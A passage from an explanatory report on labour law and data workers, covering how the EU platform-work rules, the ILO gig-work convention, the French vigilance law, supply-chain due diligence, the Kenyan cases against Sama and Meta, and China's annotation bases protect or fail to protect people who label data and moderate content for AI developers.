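The Platform Work Directive covers only work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based, so it excludes most of the workers described so far. Clickworker is a German company, but the directive does not cover its workers in Egypt. Estonia met the deadline, but Tinkogroup, an Estonian company, has most of its contractors in Ukraine.

Data protection law may reach further. Tighanimine and colleagues used the General Data Protection Regulation to request contracts for workers in Kenya and Nigeria. The regulation also gives people some protection against important decisions made entirely by software, including a right to human intervention in many cases. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in August 2026, months before the new directive was due, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

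The ILO convention could protect workers in poorer countries directly. It passed by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, and covers online work such as data labelling and content moderation, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The United States voted against it, and most of the intermediaries used by the largest AI developers have their headquarters there. The convention could still apply to American platforms, because a country that ratifies it has to regulate the platforms its own workers use. Enforcing the rules against a company with no local office would still be difficult.

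De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, analyses the convention article by article. Under it, platforms must pay what they owe in full and on time, and must explain any deductions. Employees must receive at least the applicable minimum wage, but governments need only consider a minimum for the self-employed. Platforms must also tell people before they start how far automated systems affect their access to work.

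The words "what they owe" leave a gap for marketplaces, because the convention protects payments due under law, a collective agreement or a contract. If a platform's terms let a client reject work without paying, a worker whose images the client rejects may be owed nothing. She would need a national law against unfair rejections, or a platform with its own rules against them, as Prolific has.

De Stefano reads several other articles in workers' favour. He thinks a review must involve a person who can reverse the decision, and that the ban on "unlawful" deactivation also covers arbitrary deactivation. He also argues that a platform could be "suspending" workers when it stops showing them tasks without telling them. These readings would help data workers a great deal, but courts may not accept them. De Stefano assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, and the two sides settled some of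 these articles in private, so there is little record of what they intended the wording to mean. The ILO ran out of time to finish a recommendation that would have given governments more detailed guidance.

The convention is also probably not in force yet. ILO conventions normally take effect a year after two countries ratify them, and members adopted this one less than six months ago.

### Duties on lead firms

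Tubaro and colleagues give the French vigilance law as their example of a rule that applies across company boundaries and national borders. It covers companies based in France with at least 5,000 employees there or 10,000 worldwide, counting subsidiaries. They must publish a plan that identifies risks of serious harm to people and the environment, check their subsidiaries and suppliers, and act on what they find. Someone harmed by a company's failure to do this can claim compensation, but must prove that the failure caused the harm.

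The law was already in force when the researchers found low wages and late pay in Madagascar. Many of the French clients were start-ups far below the threshold, so this does not show that the law fails. Tubaro and colleagues acknowledge that such laws may need changes to cover small AI companies. A large retailer that buys "smart" cameras from a start-up may be covered, but the people watching the images work for the start-up's supplier.

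The French law also covers managed vendors more clearly than marketplaces, because it applies to suppliers with which the company has an "established commercial relationship". A vendor that has worked for a developer for four years clearly qualifies. A marketplace platform might qualify if the developer uses it regularly, but a person who labels 20 images there for an anonymous client does not.

Courts have so far enforced procedures more readily than results. In the first judgment on the substance of the law, in December 2023, a Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to improve its risk analysis and its checks on subcontractors, but declined to prescribe specific protective measures. A company might learn from a better risk analysis that a vendor pays late, but the analysis alone would not get the workers paid.

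The EU's supply-chain directive, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, could reach the American developers because it also applies to foreign companies with large sales in the EU. The rights it protects include a living wage for employees and a living income for the self-employed, so it covers both vendor staff and marketplace workers. It also treats a lead firm's own buying practices as a possible cause of harm, so a developer that pays a vendor too little to cover wages might have to change the prices it pays.

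EU lawmakers have since weakened the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive. Under a revision that negotiators agreed in December 2025, its duties apply only to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in EU sales. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are large enough to be covered, and companies have until July 2029 to comply. The revision also drops the EU-wide rule that would have let victims claim compensation, so a worker in Nairobi seeking compensation from one of these companies would have to rely on national law.

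Even the original text offers little protection when a client leaves for business reasons. It requires reasonable notice when a company suspends or ends a relationship because of abuses it could not stop, but has no similar rule for a developer that automates the work or finds a cheaper vendor, which is how WeeTracker explained Meta's departure from Sama.

### The Kenyan cases against Sama and Meta

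Kenyan courts have considered whether a foreign client can be held legally responsible for a vendor's workers without a special law on supply chains. Daniel Motaung, whom Sama had dismissed after he tried to organise a union, sued Sama and Meta in 2022. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over a foreign company that had not employed him. The employment court rejected this argument in February 2023.

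More than 180 content moderators sued after Sama's layoffs in 2023. That June, a judge provisionally treated Meta as their principal employer and Sama as its agent, because the moderators did Meta's work on its systems and to its standards. Meta appealed, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that the cases could proceed in Kenya.

These rulings allow workers to sue Meta but don't decide whether it owes them money. That question has become more important since Sama began to liquidate, because Meta may be the only defendant able to pay.

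The judge's reasoning would probably help vendor staff more than marketplace workers, because a client that supplies the software, sets the daily targets and has hundreds of people working only for it looks much like an employer. On a marketplace, the client controls the instructions and the price but may never deal with the same worker twice. If a marketplace worker had a case at all, it would be stronger against the platform than against the client.

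Kenya's government has tried to reassure foreign clients with a Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, which went to the Senate in 2024. The bill proposed making the outsourcing firm, not its client, responsible for claims by the firm's staff. Supporters of such a rule say clients will take jobs elsewhere if they risk lawsuits over another company's employees. The risk of losing jobs is real, since one client's decision ended more than a thousand jobs in Nairobi in 2026. But under such a rule, moderators whose vendor went bankrupt would have nobody to claim against.

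### China's annotation bases

In China, the state influences whether marketplaces or managed vendors get the work. In 2024 the National Data Administration chose seven cities to develop as data annotation bases: Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei, Changsha, Haikou, Baoding and Datong. In guidance published in January 2025, the government set a target of more than 20 per cent average annual growth for the industry by 2027 and called for stronger annotation companies and more training. The labour ministry had recognised "AI trainer" as an occupation in 2020, which gives annotators a formal set of skill levels.

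These policies favour organised firms over anonymous marketplaces. A city that offers a company premises, trained recruits and public-sector orders makes it cheaper to run an office of annotators. Clients may then send that office simple work they would otherwise have posted online. Like Madagascar's tax advantages, this suggests that the type of task is not the only thing that determines whether work goes to a marketplace or a managed vendor.

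The benefits to annotators are less clear. Growth targets and company counts measure the industry's size, and a base could meet them with short contracts and piece rates. Public orders might make work steadier, but a city that loses its subsidy could lose its annotation firms as quickly as Nairobi lost Meta's work. Researchers could study the policy's effect on annotators by comparing their pay and length of employment in the seven cities with those in similar cities, before and after 2024. The government probably chose places where the industry was already growing, which could skew the comparison.

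### Whether any rule has changed conditions

The surveys, logs and audits described earlier did not track workers through a change in the law, and there seems to be no other before-and-after study of how any of these laws affected data workers. The clearest recorded improvements came after voluntary audits, not new laws.

A case involving another kind of platform worker provides some evidence that courts can force companies to act. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a 2020 ruling by Spain's Supreme Court that a rider for the delivery company Glovo was an employee, after which the authorities sought about €450 million in contributions and fines. The case shows that a state can enforce employee status against a platform, but it does not show what happened to riders' hours or monthly income. Couriers also have to work where the customers are, so their experience may not carry over to annotators.

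The Platform Work Directive should make better evidence possible. Platforms will have to tell authorities and workers' representatives how many people work through them in each country and, on request, those people's average hours and income. The missed deadline could also help, because if Italy, Slovakia, Estonia and Lithuania apply the rules a year or two before Germany and France, researchers could compare workers on the same marketplace across the two groups of countries. They would need to include workers who lost access, since average pay can rise just because a platform has closed the accounts of its lowest earners.
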